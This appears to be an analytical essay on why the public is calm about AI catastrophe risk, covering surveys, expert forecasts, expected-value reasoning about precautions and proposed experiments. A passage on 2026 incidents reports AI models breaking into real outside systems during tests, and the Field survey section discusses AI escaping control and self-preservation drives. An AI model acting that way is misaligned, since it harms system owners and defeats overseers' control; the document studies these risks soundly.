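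There can also be a long delay between the technology and the disaster. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Three of the eleven sceptics answered "never", which the researchers took to mean that they thought displacement was less than 50% likely. Displacement is not the same as catastrophe, and some participants did not consider it necessarily bad. A catastrophe could also happen before superhuman AI exists, if people used less advanced AI to cause one.

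Public timelines for AI can still help rule out one explanation for people's calm. If half of Americans expect superhuman AI within five years, that half can hardly be calm because they think the technology is far off. They may doubt that it would cause a catastrophe, or expect the catastrophe to come long after the technology. Or they may accept that a catastrophe is fairly likely and soon, and be calm for some other reason.

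### What is known about the AI half of the claim

Two of the four dimensions, spatial and social distance, have less room to vary for human extinction from AI than they had for climate change. Extinction would reach every country and every kind of person, so nobody who believes in it can expect it to happen only to strangers far away. Social distance can still depend on timing, because a person of eighty may regard a catastrophe in 2080 as somebody else's problem. Spatial distance can also matter for a disaster that leaves survivors. But for extinction itself, the main distinction to draw is between doubt about whether it will happen and beliefs about when.

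This makes one version of the claim almost too easy to satisfy. If spatial and social distance are near zero by definition, and most people expect advanced AI soon, then doubt may well be the main reason the event feels distant, whether or not it predicts people's concern.

The closest evidence on prediction comes from Germany. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) gave 1,100 people short statements about what AI might do in the next decade. Each person saw a random 15 of the 71 statements and judged whether the development would happen, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and how positive or negative they felt about it overall.

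Across the 71 statements, people did not see expected developments as clearly riskier than unexpected ones. Likelihood had a correlation of 0.15 with risk and 0.05 with overall value, whereas risk and benefit together explained about 96% of the variation in overall value. The researchers concluded that the "felt distance" of these developments did not affect how people judged their risks or benefits.

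That conclusion is too strong. With only 71 statements, a correlation of 0.15 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.09 to 0.37. The statements also differed in much more than likelihood. People least expected AI to help people have better relationships, which few would find frightening even if they were sure it would happen. They expected criminals to misuse AI and also rated this the riskiest development.

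A deeper problem is that people may take "risk" to mean severity. When asked how risky it is for AI to decide about people's deaths, they may imagine that it does and rate how bad that would be. If most people answer this way, their ratings leave out their doubt about whether it will happen. How likely they think it is could then be uncorrelated with the risk they report, even if it had a large effect on how much they worry.

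When Brauner and colleagues compared people instead of statements, those who expected more of the developments within a decade also saw more risk. The correlation was in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but it was small (0.21, or about 4% of the variation). The ten-year deadline also mixes doubt with timing, as the question about 2050 does for Ann and Ben, and the study did not measure belief in a catastrophe.

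Comparing the public with experts gives the hypothesis less support. In a second study, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues put the same 71 scenarios to 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts (*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, 2025). The experts rated the developments as more likely than the public did, but less risky.

The Forecasting Research Institute's surveys found a similar pattern for actual harm. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, while the public's median was 35%. Yet 57.5% of experts predicted that AI would have a positive overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. The public was less optimistic about AI despite doubting such a disaster more, so greater doubt does not always go with greater optimism.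 Experts differ from the public in many ways, such as how much they expect to benefit, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of doubt.

The AI half of the claim is plausible if it means that doubt is the largest psychological distance between people and an AI catastrophe. It is unproven that doubt predicts how much people worry or that changing their doubt would change their worry, and these questions matter more.

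### A study that would decide the matter

No published study appears to have measured all four dimensions for an AI catastrophe. A study that did would need an experiment as well as a survey, because a survey alone could show what correlates with concern but not what causes it.

The survey should describe two disasters, human extinction caused by AI and an AI disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. For each, people would give the chance that it happens by 2050, by 2100 and ever, with a separate box for "impossible". Those who allow some chance would then say when they think it would happen, if it did. The smaller disaster, unlike extinction, could largely spare some countries and social groups, so people would also say how likely it would be to strike their own country and people like themselves.

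To avoid the flaws of the British climate survey, the researchers should give each dimension the same number of questions and keep questions about whether people "exaggerate" the danger out of the doubt measure. When estimating the effect of dates, they should exclude people who say "impossible", since those people have no date. Besides concern, the study should measure whether people will give something up, for instance by offering participants a small bonus and letting them choose how much to donate to an organisation that works on the risk.

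For the experiment, participants would read what an imaginary panel of forecasters had concluded about extinction. Four random groups would get different versions:

| What the panel concludes | q | F(2050) | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely and late | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1% |
| More likely | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4% |
| Sooner | 0.05 | 0.8 | 4% |
| More likely and sooner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 16% |

The "more likely" and "sooner" versions both quadruple the chance of extinction by 2050, so they are comparable on that measure, but "sooner" leaves the total chance of extinction unchanged. A person who cares as much about people in 2090 as about people in 2040 should therefore react mainly to "more likely". A larger reaction to that version would support the claim about what moves concern, but it wouldn't show that anybody was irrational. The last group would show whether doubt weakens the effect of timing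 by more than expected value implies.

Participants should state their own q and date after reading, because some will infer that a sooner danger is also more likely. The researchers would need about 700 people in each of the four groups, or 2,800 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations between two versions. Separate groups would read about the smaller disaster, in versions that vary where it strikes and whom it kills. Others would read about extinction caused by climate change, with the same four combinations of q and F.

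| Part of the study | Result for the hypothesis | Result against it |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs of unworried people | Most have a q near zero, and those who allow some chance expect it within a few decades | Many have a q of 10% or more, or expect it only in the distant future |
| Prediction of concern | q predicts concern much better than dates, place or social group | Another dimension predicts it as well, or none predicts it much |
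| Experiment on AI | "More likely" raises concern and donations more than "sooner" | "Sooner" raises them as much, or neither version does |
| Comparison with climate | Timing matters more for the climate disaster than for the AI one | Both disasters show the same pattern |

The results could easily be mixed. Doubt might be the greatest distance and the best predictor of concern, while the "more likely" version hardly changes anyone's concern, perhaps because people don't believe the panel. If doubt also ranked first for the climate disaster, it would still matter for AI, but the supposed contrast between the two threats would be gone.

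## How to judge what level of concern is warranted

People may be unworried about AI because they doubt that a catastrophe will happen or because they think it is far off, but only doubt lowers the harm they should expect. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, people should weight every outcome by its probability, so a 1% chance of a death counts for less than a certain death. The theory doesn't specify how much an outcome's date should matter. A death in 2080 is as bad for the person who dies as a death next year, so anyone who counts it for less needs a further argument, perhaps that there will be time to prepare later.

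Low concern that follows from a low probability is therefore coherent. If Jon is wrong to say "never", the error lies in his probability, and evidence could correct it. Maria could be right about all the facts and still care too little about the people of 2080. (Someone who discounts unlikely outcomes more steeply than expected value does would be making a separate error.)

Doubting that a catastrophe will happen also justifies a different response from expecting one far in the future. If precautions take ten years to prepare, people may have reason to wait before preparing for a danger that begins in 2080. A low probability justifies spending less on precautions but not delaying them, because an unlikely disaster could still come soon.

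### When a precaution is worth its cost

A precaution is worth taking when

p × r × L > cost

Here p is the chance of the catastrophe if nobody takes the precaution, r is the share of that risk the precaution removes, and L is the loss.

Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, and a $10 billion precaution would cut the risk by a tenth. If the probability of catastrophe is 1%, the precaution saves 0.01 × 0.1 × 8 billion, or 8 million, expected lives, at $1,250 each. If the probability is one in a million, it saves 800, at $12.5 million each. Almost anyone would call the first price a bargain, but at the second a government could easily find a better use for the money.

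The stakes are the same in both cases, so the fact that extinction would be terrible doesn't determine how much to spend. r matters just as much as p. A precaution that does nothing has an r of zero, and one that backfires has a negative r, so no probability is high enough to justify it.

### Very small probabilities

The rule can give absurd results if the loss is large enough. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised this objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024). Some people count all the future lives that extinction would prevent, which makes the loss almost unlimited. Any probability above zero would then justify any precaution, whatever its drawbacks. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal hell makes it rational to believe in God.

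Counting only people now alive avoids the infinite version of the problem, since 800 expected lives are easy to outweigh. A milder version remains, because anyone can invent a threat, give it a one-in-a-million chance and ask for money, and a thousand people can do so at once. But when there is no evidence for a threat, there is also no evidence about which precautions would help, so r is as likely to be negative as positive.

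These objections have little force against a probability of 1%. People insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that in any given year, and this isn't considered a case of Pascal's wager. Narayanan and Kapoor worry instead that, with billions of lives at stake, a 1% estimate would justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development, even though they think the estimate has no sound basis.

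### What experts estimate

The best-known estimate comes from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts published in January 2024. Half of them saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected criticisms of the AI Impacts survey. Only about 14% of the about 20,000 researchers invited took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused because some questions required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven took part but regretted it, because the survey never specified how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell objected that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Katja Grace,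 who co-led the survey, replied that at least one survey should establish whether researchers see an existential risk, and her team had widened the pool of conferences since its earlier surveys.

Grace is right that the question was worth asking, but some sceptics are probably missing from the sample. If many people refused for Dietterich's reason, the median is too high. The survey is also nearly three years old.

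Newer panels have answered more precise questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts who make forecasts every month. In spring 2026, their median forecasts for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity were 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). These forecasts assumed nothing about the speed of AI progress.

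A second group seems far more alarmed. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025, reading one another's reasons between rounds. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations and governments add no new precautions. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

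| Who answered | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| 272 experts, late 2025 | Catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities within five years | Mean 21.5% |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity by 2100 | Median 5% |
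| Four AI models, September 2026 | AI-caused catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity by 2100 | Median 12.3% |

Most of the gap between 21.5% and the other panel's 0.3% by 2030 comes from how "catastrophe" was defined. Saeri and colleagues counted a loss of $100 billion, while the other panel required more than 800 million deaths. That panel's 62% chance of a milder event by 2050, with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, is a better comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute also reported a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 15% by 2031, which is not far from 21.5%. The two panels may hardly disagree, even though a newspaper could present them as optimists and pessimists.

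Other disagreements are real. In the 2022 tournament, everyone answered the same question, yet a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction at 12% or more and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Individual estimates vary even more. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said 25%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more and called that figure "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that the safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

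Some surveys ask experts about policy rather than the probability of a catastrophe. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That is evidence of unease, but a researcher could want a slowdown whether they thought the chance of catastrophe was 1% or 50%.

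### Why experts disagree

Part of the disagreement is about whether advanced AI would be a tool or an agent. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in machine learning and found two clusters of beliefs. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own and that people could always turn them off. People in the other cluster saw future AI as an agent that could escape control, and they expected drives such as self-preservation to emerge by themselves.

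Many of Field's experts did not know the arguments for the second view. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the idea that systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things along the way, such as staying switched on. Among those who knew "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) well, 15% thought we can always turn a badly behaved AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

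Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, but the evidence is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of only −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so the two share about 5% of their variation. People who already find the danger plausible are also more likely to read about it, which could explain some of the correlation. Field had all participants read a short passage, in most cases a warning about AI or technology, and their opinions barely changed. Only about 10% of those invited took part, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

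The survey shows that concern and scepticism can go together. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Timing matters to experts too, since 42% thought AI scientists that outperform humans were too far away to be worth worrying about.

It is hard to know which experts to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor would give more weight to superforecasters than to AI experts, because training in forecasting usually beats knowledge of the subject. But in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months even more than AI experts had. That is a reason to trust their low estimates of catastrophe a little less, but not a reason to believe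 the highest estimates, because someone can foresee rapid progress and still be wrong about its dangers.

The estimates from the four AI models in the table do not settle the matter either. In July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, but no benchmark can yet score a forecast for 2100. The models' estimates for 2050 also varied, from 1.5% to 7.5%.

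### Can such numbers guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object that all of these figures are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but no past event is similar enough to human extinction by AI to base a rate on. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and the institutions around it will develop. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgment, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

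A good track record doesn't make the judgments reliable, they argue, because it shows almost nothing about how well a forecaster judges very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second overstates every risk below 1%, some by a factor of thousands. Yet under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster is better. They also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, partly because people who fear AI are more likely to become AI safety researchers or forecasters.

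They conclude that governments should choose policies that help across a wide range of possible risk levels, even if the risk is negligible. They also conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they believe would probably increase the danger.

The point about track records is convincing, but it also applies to forecasters who put the chance of extinction far too low. Their error would never count against them, because nobody would be left to score the forecast. One reader replied to the AI as Normal Technology essay that if the probabilities are so uncertain, confidence that restrictions are unnecessary isn't justified, and that policies should also be helpful on balance if the risk is high.

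A government that refuses to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe must still decide whether to take precautions. Suppose a precaution would remove a tenth of the risk and costs as much as saving 800,000 lives by other means. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, the precaution breaks even when the probability of catastrophe, p, is 800,000 / (0.1 × 8 billion), or 0.1%. A government that accepts those figures but rejects the precaution is acting as if the risk were below 0.1%.

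Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the burden of proof isn't equal. In a liberal democracy, they say, the state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. That is a strong argument against banning open AI models based on a guess. It is a weaker argument against funding research, and it doesn't apply to an individual's worry. They also accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. If they are right, a person's concern can be warranted even when it would not yet justify a law.

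Another reader questioned whether p means anything for AI. We can ask how likely an asteroid impact is if nobody intervenes, but nobody can imagine AI development without any safety work, because companies need controllable products. The decision rule avoids most of this problem, since it only compares the future with one particular precaution to the future without it. That difference is still difficult to estimate.

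Narayanan and Kapoor have since put more emphasis on how much AI may change society. In his July 2026 talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the view of AI as a normal technology "unless and until" some break occurs, such as AI systems improving themselves. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep growing quickly, but they think the slow adaptation of people and organisations will set the pace of change. They take self-improvement seriously enough to test for it, and in their first tests expert reviewers rejected the research papers AI agents produced. They want a broad set of defences, and above all they want society to be able to withstand and recover from harm.

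Many of those defences would be worth funding even if the risk of catastrophe were tiny. Better protection for hospitals against cyberattacks is useful whoever the attacker is. But how much to spend preparing for the break that Narayanan describes depends on how likely it is. Tests of self-improvement can help estimate that likelihood, though not precisely.

### Does more uncertainty mean more expected damage?

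Climate scientists have faced similar appeals to uncertainty. Lewandowsky, Ballard and Pancost (2015), in *Uncertainty as knowledge*, argue that uncertainty is a reason to act rather than delay, because greater uncertainty usually makes the expected damage larger. Their example is the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. An analysis they describe found that when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change widened its likely range from 2–4.5°C to 1.5–4.5°C, the expected risk rose under many reasonable assumptions, even though the lower bound seemed to be good news.

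The reason is that damage grows faster than temperature. Suppose damage equals the square of the warming. If warming is certain to be 3°C, the damage is 9 units. If 1.5°C and 4.5°C are equally likely, the average warming is still 3°C, but the average damage is (2.25 + 20.25) / 2, or 11.25 units. The average is higher because going from 3°C to 4.5°C adds more damage than going from 3°C to 1.5°C removes.

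This argument does not directly apply to doubt about whether an AI catastrophe will happen at all. The expected loss is p × L, which is proportional to p, so uncertainty about p doesn't change the expected loss if the average value of p stays the same. For example, a person who is sure that the chance is 5% should expect the same loss as one who thinks it is equally likely to be 0% or 10%.

Uncertainty can still matter when it changes the average. Suppose Jon retreats from "never" to 0.1%, then admits there is a one-in-ten chance that he has misunderstood AI and that the true figure is 10%. His overall probability becomes 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10%, or about 1.1%, eleven times his 0.1% estimate. Allowing for error usually raises a very low estimate because it has little room to fall. For the same reason, it should lower a very high estimate, such as that of the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy,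 whom Field cites as putting the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%. Correcting almost any mistake in that figure would lower it.

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates uses uncertainty to argue for less concern. The paper estimates the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6% and warns that averages mislead when the possible values differ by factors of hundreds. If there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 40%, the risk is probably low, but the average is about 4.1%. Someone who must decide now should use the average, because the 40% possibility accounts for nearly all the expected deaths. But if research could reveal which risk is the real one, it would be very valuable.

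The climate argument applies better to the *size* of an AI disaster. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts spread their estimates between moderate and catastrophic harm, and took this to mean that the experts were less sure how bad the harm would be than whether it would occur. If a larger disaster does disproportionately more damage, perhaps because hospitals and food supplies fail together, this spread raises the expected loss. The argument doesn't apply to extinction, because the death toll is fixed at everyone alive.

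### What the incidents of 2026 add

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. These incidents are evidence about some of the steps that could lead to a catastrophe. They show that current models can carry out intrusions and cause harm nobody asked for, and that the people running a test can fail to contain it.

These results do not show that a model could resist a determined effort to stop it, keep itself running for months or kill large numbers of people. Breaking into a system during a hacking test also does not show that a model wants power, because that kind of action was part of the task.

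How far the incidents should raise p depends on how much more likely they were in a world heading for catastrophe than in a safe one. Someone who started at 1% would move to about 2% if the incidents were twice as likely in the dangerous world, and to about 9% if they were ten times as likely. If careless testing would have produced them equally in both worlds, the estimate would stay at 1%. People who see AI as a tool will probably think the incidents were about equally likely in either world, while those who see it as an agent will think they were more likely in the dangerous one, so the same news may widen their disagreement.

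The incidents are more informative about smaller disasters. The expert panel thought errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks were the most likely causes of an event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. An unintended intrusion into a real system is much closer to such an event than to extinction.

### Two standards

One way to judge people's concern and response is to compare them with a warranted range of probabilities. For an AI catastrophe this century, a range from about 0.3% to 20% is defensible. The bottom is close to superforecasters' 2022 median estimate for extinction, and the top matches the concerned experts' estimate in the 2023 exchange with sceptics. The range is a judgment, and someone persuaded by Narayanan and Kapoor would extend it further down, but it still supports some firm verdicts. The examples below assume a precaution that removes a tenth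 of the risk, and they measure the resources it uses by the number of lives those resources could save elsewhere.

| Cost | Break-even probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 800,000 lives | 0.1% | Worth taking anywhere in the range, so rejecting it is an underreaction |
| 40 million lives | 5% | Depends on the true probability, so neither side is clearly overreacting or underreacting |
| 400 million lives | 50% | Not worth taking anywhere in the range, so demanding it is an overreaction |

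The public could also overreact. In *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, Sinha (2026) called the alarm of September 2026 a panic over "rogue synthetic minds" and argued that such language misdirects public concern. Sinha traced the alarm to a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and to Jacob Coxon's resignation. It would be an overreaction if a few weeks of news led the public to support measures that require large sacrifices when the evidence had hardly changed, even if some concern was right. Most Americans don't seem to have gone that far. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, they want to slow AI development but not stop it. Whether a slowdown is proportionate depends on what people would give up and how much risk it would remove.

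The other standard compares people's response with the probability they state themselves, so it can be applied without agreement about the true risk. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone in her lifetime, and believes a public programme would remove a tenth of that risk. By her figures, the programme would cut her chance of being killed by half a percentage point, far more than a smoke alarm does. If she buys smoke alarms but would not pay the same amount in tax for the programme, her response does not fit her beliefs.

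A person's failure to act individually is weaker evidence of inconsistency. One donation or vote barely reduces the risk, so someone who believes in the danger may reasonably take no action individually and still support a law that binds everybody. An apparent inconsistency may also come from an unreliable stated probability rather than the person's response to the danger, since the probabilities people give can change a millionfold with the format of the question.

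People can pass either test and fail the other. Jon's calm fits his own belief but not the warranted range. A man who puts the chance of catastrophe at 60% and wants to halt all AI research whatever the consequences may also be consistent, but he is overreacting when judged against that range. A woman who puts the chance at 2% has a defensible estimate, but she can't justify opposing even a precaution that she expects to work and that costs almost nothing.

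## How to find the cause of a weak public response

Two neighbours might both do nothing about the risk of an AI catastrophe. One has never heard of it. The other, a school cook, often worries about it but can't think of anything useful a cook could do. Neither doubts that a catastrophe could happen, but a researcher who measured only what people do couldn't distinguish them from Jon, who is sure it never will.

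To learn how much of a weak response comes from doubt, researchers have to identify the people who do little for some other reason.

### Questions that separate the causes

Six questions are enough for a rough sorting:

1. "Before today, had you ever thought about whether AI could cause human extinction?"
2. "What is the chance that it will in the next 100 years?" (There is a separate box for "impossible".)
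3. "What is your main reason for that answer?"
4. "How worried are you about it?"
5. "Would you support a programme that cost you $20 a year and cut that chance by a tenth? If not, why not?"
6. "What have you done about the risk, or asked anyone else to do? If nothing, why?"

The second question needs a scale that goes far below 1%. Researchers should separately report the answers of people who had never thought about the risk.

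| Case | Answers that identify it | Does it involve hypothetical distance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never considered the risk | Had not thought about it before today | No, because there is no belief yet |
| Reasonably thinks it very unlikely | A chance well below 1%, with a relevant reason | Yes, and the doubt may be justified |
| Thinks it impossible without good grounds | "Impossible", with a mistaken reason or none | Yes, and the doubt is not justified |
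| Gives a substantial chance but treats it as zero | At least 1%, but no worry, and rejects the $20 programme because "it won't happen" | Yes, though the stated chance hides it |
| Concerned, but sees nothing useful to do or ranks other problems higher | At least 1% and some worry, but has done nothing and names an obstacle or a more important problem | No |
| Responds in proportion | At least 1%, with worry and action that fit | No |

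Doing nothing may also be a proportionate response for someone who reasonably thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely. The table lists that person separately because their inaction comes from doubt.

The hardest step is deciding whether someone's reasons for doubt are good. A person might argue that it would be extremely hard to kill everyone, including people in submarines and remote villages. That is a valid reason to think extinction is unlikely, though it doesn't show that extinction is impossible. "Computers only do what people tell them" is a poor reason, because in 2026 AI models broke into outside systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

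Researchers who fear AI will tend to find sceptics' reasons weak. Hiding respondents' probabilities from the people who grade their reasons would help, as would grading worried respondents in the same way. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 40% because of *The Terminator* has no better grounds than someone who calls it impossible because the film was silly.

The $20 question separates people who treat the risk as zero from people who care more about something else. Someone who refuses because the money would do more good against malaria is giving another problem priority. If they refuse because extinction "isn't going to happen", they are treating the risk as zero, which contradicts their own estimate unless that number was only a guess. People who refuse because they don't believe the programme would work belong with those who see nothing useful to do.

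Researchers also need to ask when people expect a catastrophe, because none of the six cases covers timing. A person who expects one in eighty years will usually end up among those who rank other problems higher. Researchers could then mistake the belief that a catastrophe is far off for a considered choice between problems.

### The reasons people gave in 2023

In 2023 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A survey found that 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities then asked a new sample of 1,101 Americans to explain their answers, and sorted the reasons of the 342 who disagreed into themes. One answer could fall under several themes.

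| Theme | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

The 23.4% who rejected extinction amount to about 80 people, or 7% of everyone in the sample. People who disagreed cited "other priorities" much more often than doubt. If doubt dominated public thinking, we might expect it to be the most common reason for disagreeing.

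A broader count is more favorable to the hypothesis. People who say that AI will stay under control, that it isn't capable of harm or that the fear comes from films also doubt that a catastrophe will happen. Adding these themes to the 23.4% gives about 40%, though the true share is lower because some answers fell under more than one theme. The share who said "not yet" was 21.6%. Doubts about whether a catastrophe will happen therefore seem to have been more common than beliefs about when, but less than twice as common.

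The statement probably increased the share of respondents who mentioned other priorities, because it prompted people to compare AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Some of these comparisons also imply doubt that an AI catastrophe will happen. One respondent called pandemics and resource wars "much more realistic threats", which is as much a judgment about likelihood as about importance.

On the other hand, many of the 23.4% said only that they did not believe AI would cause extinction, not that it was impossible. Some feared other harms. One thought the extinction risk was "overblown" and worried more about governments using AI against their own people. Rethink Priorities didn't analyse the reasons of those who agreed with the statement, some of whom may also think extinction very unlikely.

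People's reasons varied with age. Among those who disagreed, 43.3% of the younger half mentioned other priorities, compared with 27.8% of the older half. The older half was more likely to reject extinction (28.4% compared with 19.1%), although the difference was barely significant. A country's overall response could therefore be weak for different reasons in different generations.

Many respondents said that AI could not yet cause extinction and treated this as reason enough not to worry now. That conclusion follows only if there will be time to prepare once AI becomes more capable, an assumption often missing from these "not yet" answers. Some of the answers are also outdated, including one from a person who felt reassured because Siri could not take dictation reliably.

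### When a small chance counts as nothing

Some people treat a 1% chance as though it were zero, even when their own money is at stake. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, had participants bid for insurance against losing $4, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. The average bid was close to the expected loss at every probability except 1%. At 1%, some people bid nothing, while others bid much more than the expected loss of four cents. A second experiment raised the loss to $40, and the same split lasted through 50 rounds, so inexperience can't be the whole explanation.

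The public's average concern about AI could look about right even if some people ignore the risk and others worry too much. An average of stated probabilities can hide a similar split.

*Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) suggested that people may refuse to protect themselves against anything whose probability falls below some threshold, which could explain a weak public response. In its laboratory studies, people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones.

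Such a threshold can be reasonable. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, note that finding the true probability of a rare event takes effort. A sensible person may not bother if the event is probably too rare to matter. This could excuse someone who has heard a little about AI risk and looked no further, but it is a weaker excuse for someone who has already decided that the chance is 5%.

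The experiments also don't readily explain why someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% does nothing, because the split appeared only at 1%. But a 10% chance over a century is only about 0.1% a year if the risk is constant. A person who thinks one year at a time might therefore ignore a risk they would take seriously over a lifetime. Researchers could test this by asking some respondents about the next year and others about the next hundred years.

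Nobody knows the exact odds of an AI catastrophe, so an experiment that includes ambiguous odds offers a closer comparison. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger, 2012) reports an insurance experiment with large sums and very small probabilities, which were exact for some participants and ambiguous for others. Many people would pay nothing for insurance in either condition, but fewer refused when the odds were ambiguous, and those who did pay paid more. This is evidence against the idea that people generally worry less when the odds are unclear.

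In the ambiguous condition, worry affected what people would pay much more than their own probability estimates did. Raising the ambiguous probability a thousandfold had almost no effect.

This seems to conflict with *Determinants of priority for risk reduction* (Baron, Hershey and Kunreuther, 2002), which also found that worry largely explained how much people wanted action on a risk, but that worry depended largely on how likely they judged the risk to be. Both results could be right, because people who think a disaster is likely may worry more about it even if changing the probability they are given hardly affects their worry. Worry could also make a disaster seem more likely. If AI is similar, the probability people give for a catastrophe could predict their concern quite well without causing it. However, the insurance experiment used only very small probabilities, and moving from "impossible"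 to 5% might affect worry more.

### Mistaking the improbable for the impossible

Some people who say "impossible" may be confusing the improbable with the impossible. The best evidence of this comes from children. *Denying the possible* (Goulding, Shtulman and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment that Shtulman and Carey published in 2007. Children aged four to six mostly denied that anyone could keep a pet zebra or drink onion juice. They understood the question, since they agreed that a person could eat an apple and denied that a person could walk through a brick wall. Eight-year-olds accepted more of the improbable events, but far fewer than adults.

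Other researchers have replicated this finding many times, including in China and Iran. Children seem to reject events that are strange in some way beyond being unlikely. When shown a bag with ten blue marbles and one red one, they generally understand that a person might draw the red one.

Precedents make unfamiliar possibilities easier to believe. Children are more willing to believe in a pet zebra after hearing about someone with a pet elephant. Explaining how a juicer makes apple juice doesn't persuade them that cauliflower juice is possible, but explaining how it makes pickle juice helps.

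Adults accept improbable events about as readily as ordinary ones, and Goulding and colleagues report that this remains true when adults have to answer quickly. The childhood mistake therefore doesn't show that adults who dismiss AI extinction are making it too, even though an AI catastrophe is strange and unprecedented and most people have never heard a detailed account of how one could happen.

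Adults might still make this mistake about less familiar events. It is easy to see how someone could get a zebra, but much harder to see how software could end humanity. People have also confidently called flying machines and nuclear energy impossible, then seen them within their lifetimes. Researchers could give a random half of the people who say "impossible" a step-by-step account of an AI catastrophe and then ask everyone again. If many in that half switched to "very unlikely", they had probably confused "very unlikely" with "impossible". The switch would not show that their new estimate was too low.

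### Convenient doubt

People may also doubt a danger because they don't want it to be real. Someone whose savings are in AI companies has a reason to hope that the technology is safe, and so does a student who relies on a chatbot every day. Others may want to avoid worrying.

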